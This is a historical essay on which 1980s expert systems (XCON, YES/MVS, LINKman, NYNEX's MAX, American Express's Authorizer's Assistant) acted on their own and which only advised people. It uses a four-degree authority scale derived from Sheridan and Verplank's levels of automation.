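# Which 1980s expert systems reached operational use and which stayed advisory

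## What an expert system was, and what it means for one to have authority

An expert system is a computer program that solves a specialist's problem by applying explicit knowledge, usually if-then rules, that its builders collected from human experts. A group at Stanford University under Edward Feigenbaum began building such programs around 1965, and companies adopted them widely in the 1980s. Each program handled a narrow problem, such as choosing drugs for a patient's infection, finding missing parts in a computer order, or identifying the molecule that would give a laboratory reading. Some became part of daily work, such as XCON, which turned customers' orders into complete plans for a computer at the Digital Equipment Corporation. Others did well in tests but never entered regular use, most famously MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on infections.

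Even at the time, some people in the field were uneasy about how much the word "expert" promised. In *Expert Systems*, a review of successful projects, Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986) thought it more useful to ask how well a program did on a specific set of tasks than to argue over what counts as an expert. They also pointed out that a payroll program contains knowledge of accounting and taxes. But an ordinary payroll program can't use that knowledge for a second purpose. If an employee wants to know how two more deductions would change their tax bill, a programmer has to recode the program. An expert system keeps its knowledge separate from the instructions for using it, in a form that people can read and change.

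### How the programs worked

The store of rules and facts is called the knowledge base, and the part of the program that applies them is called the inference engine. The engine contains nothing about infections or computers, so it can run on a different knowledge base for another field. Software firms later sold engines with empty knowledge bases as "shells". Conventional programs mixed the knowledge with the code that applied it. Digital had tried and failed three times to automate its orders before XCON, and Bobrow and colleagues partly blamed this mixing, which made it hard to see how the pieces of the program affected one another, or to add to them as the company learned more.

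Getting the rules was slow work. A "knowledge engineer", usually a programmer with some training in artificial intelligence, went through cases with a specialist, asked what had led to each decision and wrote the answers up as rules. Then the engineer ran the program on new cases and the specialist pointed out its mistakes. Experts were busy, and they did not all know the same things. Bobrow and colleagues report that when Xerox set out to build a program for designing the paper path inside copiers, the team found the knowledge scattered among many engineers. Some could produce plausible designs but not analyse them, while others mainly analysed their colleagues' designs. Sellers of shells often claimed that specialists would soon write the rules themselves. This seldom happened, because the rules were still code and a misplaced comma could break one.

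Three invented rules about a shop freezer are enough to show what an engine does with them:

1. IF the freezer is warm inside AND its motor is running, THEN the freezer is running without cooling.
2. IF the freezer is running without cooling AND thick frost covers the coil, THEN the freezer needs defrosting.
3. IF the freezer is warm inside AND the food has been soft since yesterday, THEN the food must go in the bin.

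Forward chaining starts from the known facts and applies whichever rules match. Suppose the shopkeeper types in four facts: the freezer is warm inside, the motor is running, there is thick frost on the coil, and the food has been soft since yesterday. Rules 1 and 3 match straight away. Rule 2 does not, because it needs the fact that the freezer is running without cooling, which has not yet been established. The engine needs a policy for choosing between matching rules, and the simplest is to take them in order. It therefore applies rule 1, which adds the fact that rule 2 needs. Rule 2 then gives the conclusion that the freezer needs defrosting, and rule 3 gives the conclusion that the food is unfit to eat. The engine stops because no rule can add anything more.

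Backward chaining starts from a question, in this case whether the freezer needs defrosting, and looks for the facts that would answer it. The engine searches for a rule with that conclusion and finds rule 2, which has two conditions. The first, that the freezer is running without cooling, is the conclusion of rule 1, so the engine turns to rule 1's conditions. No rule leads to either of those, so the program asks the shopkeeper whether the freezer is warm inside and whether the motor is running. If both answers are yes, rule 1 holds, and the program asks about frost on the coil. If the motor is off, rules 1 and 2 both fail, and nobody has to unpack the freezer to look at the coil. Either way, the program never asks about the food, because rule 3 has no bearing on the question.

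XCON chained forward, which suits a job where the order supplies most of the facts at the start and the system must work out the finished plan. MYCIN chained backward, which suits diagnosis because establishing a fact may require a laboratory test and doctors have little patience for irrelevant questions. Both methods leave a record of the rules used, so a user who wonders why the motor matters can read rule 1. Many systems also attached a number to each rule to record how strongly the conclusion followed, because specialists are often uncertain.

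None of the three rules includes the reason frost stops a freezer from cooling. Bobrow and colleagues called systems of this kind "shallow". They included MYCIN, which had rules to get from symptoms to diseases but no model of how a disease causes symptoms or how a drug cures it. Programs that reasoned from first principles were usually too slow for real work, and for most purposes they judged shallow systems the most effective then available. But they noted a drawback: the rules often don't specify the limits of the knowledge behind them. If somebody has propped the freezer door open, the inside will be warm, the motor will run and frost may well cover the coil, so the system will recommend defrosting. Nothing in the knowledge base marks this as a case for a person who can see the door.

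### Why companies and hospitals wanted them

Around 1980, expert systems were attractive mainly because experts were scarce. A hospital might have only one specialist in infections, or none, though patients could fall ill at any hour. A manufacturer with a growing catalogue might depend on a few people who knew which parts went together. In principle, a program could make the same knowledge available everywhere at any hour and give the same answer to the same case each time. The Stanford researchers looked for fields where expertise was valuable and complicated, which led them to infectious disease and the identification of unknown molecules.

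People expected more from expert systems than they could deliver. Bobrow and colleagues warned that wanting a system that could make money on the stock market did not make it possible to build one. They also thought the name "expert system" had done damage inside Digital, where managers nearly cancelled the XCON project three times, partly because people expected an "instant expert" and got a prototype that made mistakes.

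### Use is one question and authority is another

Histories of the field repeat the figure that two thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, used expert systems in their daily business during the 1980s. Even if the figure is accurate, it shows only that the programs were running, not whether a clerk glanced at the output, corrected and signed it, or never saw it.

An expert system was in routine use if people other than its developers used it regularly on real cases. Its authority was the extent to which its output took effect without a person deciding that it should. A system could have either without the other. A farmer who reads the weather forecast every morning but decides for himself when to cut the hay is making routine use of a forecast that has no authority. A factory that lets a program run a machine unchecked for a week's trial, then never uses it again, has given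 the program authority without putting it into routine use. MYCIN had neither. Its builders meant it to advise doctors and leave the prescription to them, and doctors on the wards did not use it even for advice.

The expert systems of the 1980s can be sorted by four degrees of authority. The lowest is advice, where a person decides and may ignore the system or never consult it, as a driver may with satellite navigation. The second is the draft for approval, where the system produces the finished work and a person checks each case before it takes effect. Tax software does this when it fills in a return for the taxpayer to read and sign. The third is action with referral, where the system settles ordinary cases itself and passes the rest to a person. An automatic passport gate, for example, opens for most travellers and sends the others to an officer. The highest is action alone, where the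 output takes effect in every case and people intervene only afterwards or in an emergency. A thermostat works this way when it turns on the boiler without anyone's approval.

Action with referral, unlike the other degrees, requires a way to sort the ordinary cases from the odd ones. A shallow knowledge base may give no sign that a case is odd, as with the propped-open freezer, so either the builders write extra rules to detect odd cases or somebody outside the program does the sorting.

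### The scale from undersea robots

These degrees come from a scale of automation that two engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology drew up for the remote control of underwater vehicles. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people control these vehicles and their mechanical arms from a distance, and how much of the job a computer could take over. According to Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Sheridan and Verplank did not think fully independent machines were available for such work, and they offered levels of automation as a way to get some of the benefit without them. The original table ran to three pages and set out what the human and the computer did at each level. Most later authors print a condensed list of ten levels. The table below groups these levels and shows the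 nearest degree of authority for each group.

| Level | What the computer does | Nearest degree of authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | None |
| 2 to 4 | Offers all the options, a short list, or a single suggestion | Advice |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Draft for approval |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Between draft for approval and action alone |
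| 7 to 9 | Acts, and informs the person always, on request, or when the program so determines | Action alone |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | Action alone |

Four degrees are coarser than ten levels, but levels 7 to 10 differ in what the computer reports after the event, which matters less to the question of who decided. Sheridan seems to have been relaxed about the exact number. *Automation as alien* (Sheridan, 2014), an article for air traffic controllers and pilots, gives a version with nine steps, and Johnson and colleagues quote an earlier remark by Sheridan that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected".

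Action with referral has no row in the 1978 table because the heading limited the table to "a single elemental decisive step". Referral concerns a stream of cases, in which the computer acts alone on some and hands over others. The limit to a single step also matters when describing a particular program's authority, because the description has to name the decision it refers to. Johnson and colleagues observe that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the task is small enough. A program might choose a part with nobody checking and still have no say over whether the order ships.

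Their other objection is to ranking a computer that offers options below one that picks among them. If the computer has filtered the options and the person has no other way of learning what they were, it is not obvious who holds the power. A doctor who sees a list of three likely diseases is free to choose among them but may never think of a fourth. Similarly, a clerk who signs two hundred drafts a day probably does not read them all, and on days when the clerk reads none, the system is in effect acting alone. In documents of the period, the formal rule about who may overrule a program is easier to find than a count of how often anyone did, but the count is better evidence where both exist.

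*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) objects to the scale on different grounds. It argues that designers can and should have a great deal of both human and computer control, whereas a single line from one to the other implies that more of one must mean less of the other. That seems right as a guide to design. The four degrees also run along a single line and would make a poor guide to design, but they are meant only to record who made an output take effect. The same paper describes a refinement that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000, which splits automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Expert systems mostly did the middle two. A person or another machine had to supply the facts and act on the result, which was enormously harder in some workplaces than in others.

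Sheridan, for one, placed expert systems at the modest end. Sheridan (2020), in *Forty-five years of man-machine systems*, an essay that treats the years from 1970 to 1985 as the recent past, calls them "advice-giving" and describes them as beginning to prove their worth in work such as medical diagnosis and the management of investments. For a good many systems that was accurate. Others went further and settled matters that people had settled before, and there are four main candidates for what made the difference:

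- Organisations may have granted authority where a mistake would cost time or money and withheld it where a mistake could injure or kill.
- The law may have kept systems advisory, because a company or a doctor who let a program decide could face a lawsuit or a regulator when it went wrong.
- What counted may have been verifiability, that is, how cheaply, quickly and certainly someone could tell that an output was wrong.
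- The obstacle may have been the expense of integration, which means connecting a system to the data, machines and habits of a workplace, and of upkeep, the continuing work of correcting and extending its knowledge base as the subject changed.

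## How XCON took over order configuration at Digital Equipment Corporation

John McDermott, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, developed XCON for Digital between December 1978 and the end of 1980. He called the program R1 in his papers, while Digital called it XCON. Its first two years are unusually well documented because McDermott wrote frankly about its mistakes.

Most manufacturers offered a few standard systems with a short list of options. Digital let customers choose from a long list of parts, so most of the systems it sold were one of a kind, according to *The Formative Years*, McDermott's 1981 history of the project. An order listed parts without showing where they went, and it often left some out. A disk drive needs a controller, the controller's circuit boards need slots of the right type, the slots need room in a box, and the box needs a cabinet. All of these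 need power and cables of the right length.

Before XCON, technical editors configured orders in the plants where Digital assembled and tested its machines. *R1 And Beyond*, Polit's 1984 account from inside Digital, describes them checking each order for incompatible parts, then writing the assembly instructions. They had become a bottleneck. A typical order for the VAX-11/780, the first model XCON configured, had about 90 components, including cabinets and cables.

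The editors had to know more than 3,300 facts about components, in addition to the rules for how the parts go together. *R1*, McDermott's 1980 technical report on the program, counts about 420 components that Digital supported for this one model, with about eight relevant properties each. Digital had no single list of these facts, and compiling one took about three months of an engineer's time. Many of the rules existed only in the experts' heads.

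The project nearly began with Digital's older PDP-11 line, which was the bigger configuration problem. The PDP-11 had more than ten times as many components as the model chosen instead, and looser rules about combining them. McDermott thought Digital would probably never have adopted XCON if the project had started with the PDP-11.

### How the program laid out a computer

XCON kept facts about components in a database. The entry for one disk drive gave its dimensions, its voltage, and the controller and cable it needed. The database also held templates of the cabinets, with coordinates for each space inside, so that the program could track the remaining space and give every part an exact position. A separate working memory held the order and the partly finished layout. XCON had 772 rules by the spring of 1980, each of which changed the working memory when a particular situation arose there.

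The work went through six main subtasks in a fixed order, which McDermott took from the way the experts did it:

1. Check the order for gross faults, such as mismatched voltages or a device with no controller, and correct them where possible.
2. Fill the cabinet that holds the processor and memory, and any extension to it.
3. Put boxes into the expansion cabinets, and put the circuit boards for peripheral devices into the boxes.
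4. Add panels to those cabinets.
5. Arrange the equipment on the floor.
6. Work out the cables.

Human editors differed from XCON mainly at the first step. XCON began by checking the order for problems, and 196 of its rules were used only for this. Human editors tended to assume that an order was sound and deal with problems as they found them, which saves time on a good order but can mean redoing half the layout on a bad one.

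Neumann (1988), in *Configuration Expert Systems*, a review of programs of this kind, prints an English version of one XCON rule. In plainer words it goes like this:

- IF the current subtask is assigning power supplies,
- AND a module of a certain class is already in a cabinet, at a known position,
- AND that cabinet still has room for a power supply,
- AND the order has no unused power supply,
- AND the program knows what voltage and frequency the components run on,
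- THEN look up a power supply that matches and add it to the order.

The first condition prevents the rule from applying until its subtask begins. The other conditions describe a partly configured computer in which a module has no power source. The action changes the order so that a rule for installing an available power supply can apply. This is forward chaining, as in the freezer example, but with a few hundred more rules and many more facts.

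Several rules usually matched at the same time. Often the order made no difference, but when one rule covered a special case of another, XCON applied the more specific rule. This policy also determined when each subtask ended. Every subtask had a closing rule whose only condition was that the subtask was current. Since every other rule in the subtask was more specific, the closing rule could run only when nothing else matched. Small subtasks were nested inside larger ones and repeated as needed. In a run that Neumann reproduces, XCON starts on one cabinet at step 235 and on the next at step 353, and assigns power supplies four times in between.

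McDermott had expected the program to work by trial and error, with some rules proposing a step and others testing whether it had gone wrong. The testing rules were almost never needed. If XCON placed the parts in a suitable order, it knew enough at each step to choose a placement that it would not have to undo later by backtracking. *R1*, McDermott's shorter conference paper from 1980, shows why avoiding backtracking mattered so much. On average, three different rules could follow any given rule, and laying out an order took about a thousand steps, so a program that explored the alternatives would never have finished.

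The one exception was the placement of circuit boards on the unibus, a channel shared by many peripheral devices. The sequence of the boards affected how well the computer ran, but the best sequence might not fit the space, and XCON could not tell until it had tried to place all the boards. It estimated the space required and, if there seemed to be enough, tried the best sequence. If that failed, it restarted the subtask and allowed small departures from the best sequence wherever they saved space. If that failed too, it allowed any departure that saved space. As a last resort, it added another box to the order and began again. McDermott found that XCON rarely went through more than two failed sequences.

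### Twelve mistakes in fifty orders

Digital would not pay for XCON until it had seen a working version, so McDermott built a prototype of about 250 rules that could handle simple orders. He demonstrated it to some 60 people at the company in April 1979. McDermott guessed that the program had about half the knowledge it needed and that adding the rest would take four or five months, and this guess "somehow became a commitment". By the end of September, XCON had to lay out at least 75% of its orders correctly and be easy to correct when it got one wrong.

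XCON met the deadline with a day and a half to spare. By then it had about 750 rules, three times as many as the prototype. When experts explained a mistake in its layouts, they usually remembered several related rules that nobody had mentioned. McDermott was surprised that handling special situations took twice as much knowledge as the basic job.

In October and November 1979, Digital formally tested XCON. The program configured the 50 most recent orders in groups of ten, and six experts reviewed the results. They spent eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about an hour on each of the rest. After each group, McDermott corrected the faulty rules, an engineer corrected the faulty component descriptions, and XCON ran the failed orders again. The experts found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten of them involved a level of detail that human editors didn't bother to work out.

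The 12 pieces of faulty knowledge described in the conference paper do not quite give an error rate, because several of them could have spoiled the same order. If each spoiled a different order, XCON got 38 of the 50 right, or 76%, just over the promised 75%. The program was also improving during the test, since corrections from one group of orders went in before the next group. The six experts thought XCON would probably do better than people, whose attention wanders, but McDermott gives no figures for people, and nobody seems to have counted how often the technical editors got an order wrong.

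They were nevertheless impressed and recommended that Digital start using XCON regularly in at least one plant and extend it to the others as soon as possible.

### The editor becomes a supervisor

The test was meant to establish whether XCON was expert enough to be used in place of human experts. Digital concluded that it was, but still had a person check the program's work. When regular use began in January 1980, the technical editor for the VAX-11/780 became XCON's "supervisor" and examined the diagrams it drew. Correct diagrams went to the technicians for assembly, and mistakes went back to be fixed. Fixes to faulty rules had to wait for McDermott's monthly visit.

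In this report's terms, XCON was producing a draft for approval. It had taken over drawing the layout, which was most of the editor's work. McDermott describes this as the easy part of introducing the program at Digital. The company wanted to disturb the existing process as little as possible, and an editor who already knew what a good layout looked like could stay at the same step in the process.

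From May 1980, supervisors at Digital filled in a problem report whenever they believed XCON had got a layout wrong. By the end of the year they had reported problems with about 40% of the orders, which is good evidence that they were reading the drafts before signing them. For most systems of the period, it is hard to know whether the person approving the drafts really read them.

An engineer looked at each report to decide whether the layout really was wrong, and if so why. The reports divided fairly evenly among five causes:

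- The database described a component wrongly.
- A rule was wrong.
- A rule was missing.
- Someone had entered the order incorrectly.
- The layout was fine, and the person reporting it was confused.

The first three were faults in XCON's own data or rules. If each report concerned one order and had one cause, XCON was at fault in about 24% of the orders it processed (three fifths of 40%), typing errors affected about another 8%, and the supervisor was mistaken about a further 8%. The actual error rates could have been higher, because supervisors could report only the errors they noticed.

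This disturbed many people at Digital, who had expected after the test that XCON would soon get at least 90% of orders right. McDermott explained that the program was still very inexperienced and had met only a tiny fraction of the orders a customer might place. That is surely correct, but the expectation was odd, because nothing in the 1979 results suggested that XCON would get 90% of new orders right without much more work. Twelve mistakes in 50 orders is also 24%, so by this crude measure XCON did about as well in the plants as in the test, and about as well as McDermott had promised. The match is partly luck, because by the middle of 1980 the average order had grown more complicated and McDermott's team had rewritten the program.

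McDermott suggests several reasons why the program survived such a year. It was improving noticeably. Few people depended on it at first, and those nearest to it wanted it to succeed and were "willing to shut their eyes" when it made mistakes. Its spokesmen inside Digital also tried to keep expectations low, though these evidently remained too high. The supervisor surely helped too, although McDermott doesn't mention this. An error rate of one in four was tolerable in a draft that someone would check, but it would have been a disaster if the layouts had gone straight to the technicians.

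### Who decides what the customer has bought

In July 1980 a manager at the plant using XCON complained that the program was less useful because it added missing parts to incomplete orders, as the power supply rule does. This surprised McDermott, since adding missing parts was one of the main reasons for building the program.

When an order was incomplete, the plant assembled what it could from the listed parts, without adding any, while somebody asked the customer about the parts that could not yet be connected. The customer might have forgotten to order something, or might want the extra parts as spares for another machine. XCON's layout was helpful in showing that the order was incomplete, but it showed a computer that the customer had not ordered. About 20% of orders were incomplete, and technicians could not use the diagrams for them.

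The repair took less than a month of one person's work and about 50 rules. XCON now laid out an incomplete order twice. On the first pass, it added the missing parts as before and noted which ordered parts needed them. It then marked those ordered parts as not to be installed and laid out the rest, which gave the plant a diagram of what it could build.

This small change to the program limited XCON's authority in a way the error reports don't show. The power supply rule was correct about the hardware, since the module would not run without a power supply. But it was wrong for the plant because it also determined what the customer would be sent and charged for, which Digital left to the customer. XCON had been making that decision in its drafts only because its builders, who thought of configuration as a technical problem, hadn't noticed that it was a separate decision. After the change, XCON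 still worked out what was missing, but people decided what to do about it.

By June 1980 Digital's sales organisation had begun running orders through XCON on the day they came in, since it made more sense to complete an order while the customer was still at hand. McDermott was already planning XSEL, a companion program to help salespeople choose the parts.

More requests followed once the plant had its two-pass version. Some customers bought large numbers of nearly identical computers for a particular purpose, and McDermott's team added about 100 rules so that XCON could follow the special layout guidelines a group at Digital had written for these orders. Another 100 or so rules dealt with floor plans. Until then XCON had placed everything in a straight line, as if the room were endlessly long, so the exact length of some cables could not be worked out. Problem reports led to roughly 100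 more rules. The rewrite earlier in 1980 had cut the program to about 500 rules by merging duplicates and dropping tests that had no effect, but by December it was back up to about 850.

During the same months XCON spread to all of Digital's assembly plants in the United States, and in October Digital's own staff extended it to a second model, the VAX-11/750. The company had formed a group of 12 to look after the program, five of them to work on the rules, and in January 1981 this group took over from Carnegie Mellon.

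### Did anyone stop checking?

XCON was certainly in routine use from then on. Polit wrote in 1984 that it configured the orders for every VAX-11 computer built in the United States, and called it a dependable system, far superior to the one Carnegie Mellon had delivered. It is much less clear how far its authority grew. Polit does not give an accuracy rate or say whether the supervisors still checked each layout.

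McDermott, who built XCON, ended the 1981 history with a worry that its supporters at Digital thought of it as an ordinary program, which somebody could eventually finish and free of bugs. McDermott thought of it as an expert that would always make some mistakes, and wrote that "when experts are finished, on the other hand, they're dead." McDermott wondered whether Digital, or any large company, would be "emotionally prepared" to give much responsibility to a program that everyone knew to be fallible. In the middle of 1981, with the error rate already falling, McDermott was still writing about serious responsibility for XCON as something for the future.

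The other hint is a phrase in KubeDojo's *The Rule-Based Fortune*, an unsigned online history that draws on a 1984 retrospective by McDermott and Judith Bachant of Digital. In describing how the work of Digital's human experts changed, it refers to "former technical editors". If the editors had moved to other jobs by 1984, perhaps nobody was still approving every layout. But someone with another title could have kept doing so, and a phrase in a secondary account is weak evidence.

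I can't reliably date XCON's takeover of order configuration. Throughout 1980, its layouts were drafts that people had to approve, and around a quarter of them were wrong. The program later became reliable enough for Digital to depend on it. The natural next step would have been to let XCON gradually handle more orders itself and refer only the unusual ones to people, but supervisors may also have simply read less carefully as they found fewer mistakes. Either way, technicians still had to build the machine, and they would have found it hard to overlook a part that didn't fit.

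### The famous figures

Most short accounts of XCON give only three figures. Middlesex University's lecture notes, *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, give the usual version, in which by 1986 XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy and was saving Digital $25 million a year. None of these figures appears in McDermott's early papers or in Polit's article, and their origin is unclear.

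The 80,000 orders are a running total, which makes the figure believable. XCON configured just over 500 orders in roughly its first half year. To reach 80,000 by 1986, it would have needed to average about 13,000 a year, more than ten times that early rate, but it had expanded from one model in one plant to most of what Digital made. *The AI That Saved a Company $40 Million a Year*, a blog post about the events of 1986, misstates the total as 80,000 orders per year.

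The 95 to 98% accuracy figure is harder to interpret because it depends on what counts as a mistake. In the 1979 test, XCON made 12 mistakes on 50 orders. Assuming that each fell in a different order, it was right 76% of the time. But only two of the mistakes were at the level of detail at which human editors worked, and counting only those two raises its accuracy to 96%, within the later range before XCON had entered any plant. The later figure may well reflect real improvement, since Digital had years of error reports to learn from. But without a definition of a mistake, it can't be compared with the 24% figure from 1980 to show how much XCON improved, and it doesn't show that people had stopped checking.

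The savings are even vaguer. The $25 million is usually explained by Digital giving away fewer free parts to make up for its technicians' errors, assembling machines faster and having happier customers. Digital could in principle have added up the free parts from its accounts, but the value of happier customers depends on the estimator's judgment. The lecture notes say only that XCON "was reckoned" to be saving this amount, without saying by whom, and the blog post's $40 million estimate is also unattributed. In 1989 members of Digital's own team put the savings at tens of millions of dollars a year, which is consistent with both figures.

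There is no strong reason to doubt that XCON saved Digital a lot of money, but it could have done so at any of the upper three degrees of authority. An editor can get through far more orders by correcting nearly finished layouts than by starting from parts lists, so XCON could have cleared the bottleneck Digital built it for even if every draft needed a signature.

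## Other business and industrial systems: which acted and which advised

Two lists give some idea of how many expert systems there were besides XCON. In 1986 Bruce Buchanan, one of the builders of MYCIN, listed about sixty in routine use or field test. Eom's *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)*, published in 1996, found records of 440 business systems in use.

The two numbers can't be used to calculate a growth rate, because Buchanan counted field tests, which may not lead to operational use, while Eom collected fourteen years of publications. Publication also lags behind use. In Eom's survey, 97% of the papers date from 1986 or later, although XCON had been configuring Digital's orders since 1980.

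Both lists must miss many systems. If two thirds of the Fortune 500 used expert systems, one system at each of those roughly 330 companies would make up three quarters of Eom's list. That leaves little room for additional systems at the same companies, or for systems at smaller firms and firms outside the United States. Either the Fortune 500 figure is too high or most systems were never described in print, and quite possibly both.

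Secrecy explains part of the gap. In *Expert systems in UK business*, D'Agapeyeff and Hawkins set out to update a 1984 survey for the British government's Alvey research programme, but gave up on producing a count because companies had become too guarded. They left out banks, which they judged were not ready to talk. People at the companies they did visit spoke most freely about their simplest systems, and said less about projects that came closer to giving the company a competitive edge. Most of the working systems were simple, and a typical one took three months to two years of one person's time to build. Even the most experienced companies had only eight to twelve in operation.

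So the published record probably underrepresents the systems that companies valued most. It also underrepresents programs that nobody used, because builders and sellers wrote most of the papers, and they seldom publish accounts of such programs.

Like the Fortune 500 figure, both lists record whether systems were used, not whether they had the authority to act. *Expert Systems in Production and Operations Management*, a survey of 74 knowledge engineers, covered the extent of use, the benefits and the dealings with end users, but not whether the system or its user made the decisions. Finding that out requires examining individual cases.

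### Running a mainframe at night

A large IBM mainframe of the 1980s needed a team of operators around the clock. They loaded tapes and paper, answered the phone and watched several consoles for messages about problems. When a message appeared, an operator typed queries to find out more and then commands to fix the problem. In 1982 IBM's Watson Research Center, in New York State, began a project to automate the console work with rules. The resulting system, YES/MVS, was named after MVS, the operating system it managed. It received the messages an operator would see and could send the same commands.

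JESQ, the best-described part of YES/MVS, is the subject of its builder's University of Pennsylvania thesis, *An Expert Systems Approach to Realtime, Active Management of a Target Resource* (Klein, 1985). Klein explains that JESQ monitored the space where jobs and their output wait their turn. If that space ran out, the operators had to restart the system, which could inconvenience every user for a long time.

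Klein reproduces a run in which space is getting short. JESQ takes the main processor offline to keep the shortage from getting worse, and prompts the operator to check a printer that has dropped out. It raises the length limit on that printer so it can take bigger jobs once it is back. One user has a million lines of output waiting, so JESQ gives him ten minutes to deal with it, then copies the output to tape and removes it from the queue. When enough space is free again, JESQ undoes its temporary changes, such as the higher printer limit.

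JESQ leaves one step undone, returning the user's output to the queue, because that might fill the queue again and the program could keep moving the same file back and forth forever. Instead, it lists the file for the operator, who often phones the user to ask whether the output matters.

At the Watson center, JESQ gave advice during the day and sent its own commands at night. Klein doesn't explain why, though presumably fewer users were on the system at night. A table listed which commands the program could send and which it could only suggest, and operators could switch between the two modes in software. YES/MVS therefore can't be classified simply as advisory or not, because the same rules could either advise or act, depending on the setting.

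JESQ was awkward to use for advice because it could produce recommendations faster than operators could carry them out. Some had expired by the time an operator got to them, and several about the same device could pile up on the screen. Ignored recommendations were also hard to learn from, because Klein could not tell whether the recommendation was wrong or the operator was busy.

Klein tested most of JESQ's actions by deliberately flooding the queue with jobs and disabling devices while operators watched. The program did what the operators thought it should. But Klein had too little data for a formal evaluation and reports no success rate, so the thesis is good evidence that IBM let the program act but much weaker evidence that it acted well. The Watson center was also a research laboratory trying out its own invention, unlike most companies that adopt new software.

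General Motors' research laboratories had several MVS systems that together produced over 60,000 console messages a day. The staff had written a library of small programs, each triggered by a particular message. These handled simple responses but not problems that took several steps and depended on what else was going on. *Expert Operator* (Chekaluk, Finkel and colleagues, 1989), a joint paper by General Motors and IBM, describes the replacement, which used a second version of YES/MVS.

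Expert Operator looked for problems and chose the remedy meant for the most severe one. It broke ties by expected effectiveness, then by which remedy would disrupt the system least. Some remedies were drastic. For example, every three minutes the program checked a queue that normally emptied almost at once and purged any job stuck there for more than a minute.

Each type of problem had its own switch between advisory and active mode. New rules went into daily use as advice almost as soon as they were written, and full active use began a few months after the first rules. By 1989 all but the newest rules were active, and operators saw explanations only if they asked for them. The system ran unattended on weekends and at other quiet times.

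People watched a rule's advice for a while before letting it act, one kind of problem at a time. Digital might have handed over work to XCON in the same gradual way, but the XCON papers don't show this. Chekaluk and colleagues are confident that the computers became more reliable and needed less of the operators' attention, but they give no figures and admit that such gains are hard to measure.

### A cement kiln

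LINKman belongs with these two. Blue Circle, a British cement company, and Sira, an instrument research firm, developed it in the mid-1980s to control cement kilns. A kiln is a long, slowly turning tube in which powdered rock is heated until it fuses into lumps. Too little heat leaves the cement unusable, and too much wastes fuel and damages the lining. Operators controlled the heat using rules of thumb about the exhaust gases and the effort needed to turn the tube. LINKman applied similar rules to the instrument readings and adjusted the fuel, rock feed and airflow by itself. Operators could take back control at any time.

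LINKman is usually said to have lowered fuel bills. Comparing bills before and after is not strong evidence of this, because fuel use also depends on the rock, the coal and the age of the kiln lining. It is clearer that LINKman acted rather than advised. While it was switched on, it made adjustments without anyone approving each one, and a controller that needed approval every few minutes would have been of little use.

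### Sending out the repair technician

NYNEX, the parent of the telephone companies for New York and New England, used an expert system called MAX to decide where repair technicians should go. When a customer reported a fault, a clerk noted the symptoms and started an automatic electrical test of the line. Before MAX, the report and test readings went to a maintenance administrator, who decided where the fault was. A wrong guess could send a technician to the customer's home when the fault was in a cable down the street.

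Merz, Pazzani and Danyluk (1996), in *Tuning Numeric Parameters to Troubleshoot a Telephone-Network Loop*, describe MAX as doing the same job as the administrator. It had over 150 rules and five possible outputs:

- Send a technician to the telephone exchange.
- Send a technician to the cable.
- Send a technician to the customer's home.
- Run another test.
- Pass the case to a human administrator.

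A simplified rule in the paper compares a voltage reading with two thresholds. If the reading reaches the higher one, MAX sends someone to the customer's home. If it reaches only the lower one, MAX holds the case for further testing. If it reaches neither, MAX sends someone to the cable. Each site could set its own thresholds because equipment and habits differed. According to slides from UC Irvine, where Merz and Pazzani worked, there were over 100 sites and 16 adjustable values.

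MAX clearly acted on cases itself, though it could refer hard ones. The human administrators could not pass hard cases to one another.

Its accuracy is much less clear. NYNEX collected 500 faults from one region and asked two to four experts to diagnose each. When four experts answered and most of them agreed, the researchers counted only the majority's answer as correct. Otherwise, they accepted any expert's answer. By this generous standard, MAX was right on 331 of the 500 faults (66.2%). On average, 1.84 of the five possible answers were acceptable for each fault, so random guessing would have scored 36.8%.

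The researchers got the two-thirds score using only part of MAX's knowledge base, because NYNEX treated the full version as a trade secret. In other studies, NYNEX found that MAX generally did at least as well as experienced administrators. The experts in this study also gave nearly two different answers per fault between them, so an administrator marked the same way would have lost points too. MAX had been in use since 1990, sending out technicians, and NYNEX evidently thought it was enough for the program to be faster than the people who had been making the same guesses and about as accurate.

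*An Autonomous Distributed Expert System for Switched Network Maintenance* (1988) describes TOPAS-ES, a program for AT&T's long-distance network that diagnosed faults on trunks, the lines that connect exchanges. It fetched trouble reports and ordered measurements without being asked, and copies of the program exchanged messages so that they could test a trunk from both ends. These were all steps towards a diagnosis, so "autonomous" describes the testing, which committed the company to far less than sending someone out to repair a line.

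### Approving the charge

American Express set no fixed spending limit on its main cards, so when a shop asked whether to accept a large or unusual charge, the company had no simple number to check it against. A conventional mainframe program handled the straightforward requests and referred the others to employees called authorizers. The company put an expert system, the Authorizer's Assistant, between the program and the authorizers, and was using it across the United States by November 1989.

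*The Credit Assistant* (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992), a paper on the successor to the Authorizer's Assistant, gives the fullest description of the earlier program's authority. According to the paper, the Authorizer's Assistant took the charges that the mainframe program had referred, settled some automatically, and sent the rest to an authorizer with its advice. The hardest cases therefore still reached a person. This suited the program's limits, since it could not, for instance, learn anything from the name of the shop or make allowances for a customer with a family emergency.

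Dr. Dobb's, a magazine for programmers, wrote in the early 1990s that the system did the work of 700 authorizers and that estimates of the savings ran to tens of millions of dollars. The figure of 700 doesn't show how many charges the program settled alone, since some of the gain may have come from advice that let authorizers handle more calls. The 1992 paper doesn't specify whether the program could refuse a charge on its own or only approve one. The system was still in production after 13 years, according to an interview on the BizRules website.

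The Credit Assistant, which American Express had in use nationwide by December 1991, helped credit analysts review accounts that statistical models had flagged as risky, perhaps because of late payments. An account could stay under review for weeks and pass through many analysts. Before the new program, an analyst needed 22 computer transactions on average to resolve a case. The Credit Assistant gathered the information in one transaction, highlighted what mattered and recommended what to do, from looking again in a few weeks to cancelling the card. It also took account of state law, since a debt collection method that was legal in Minnesota might be illegal in Maine.

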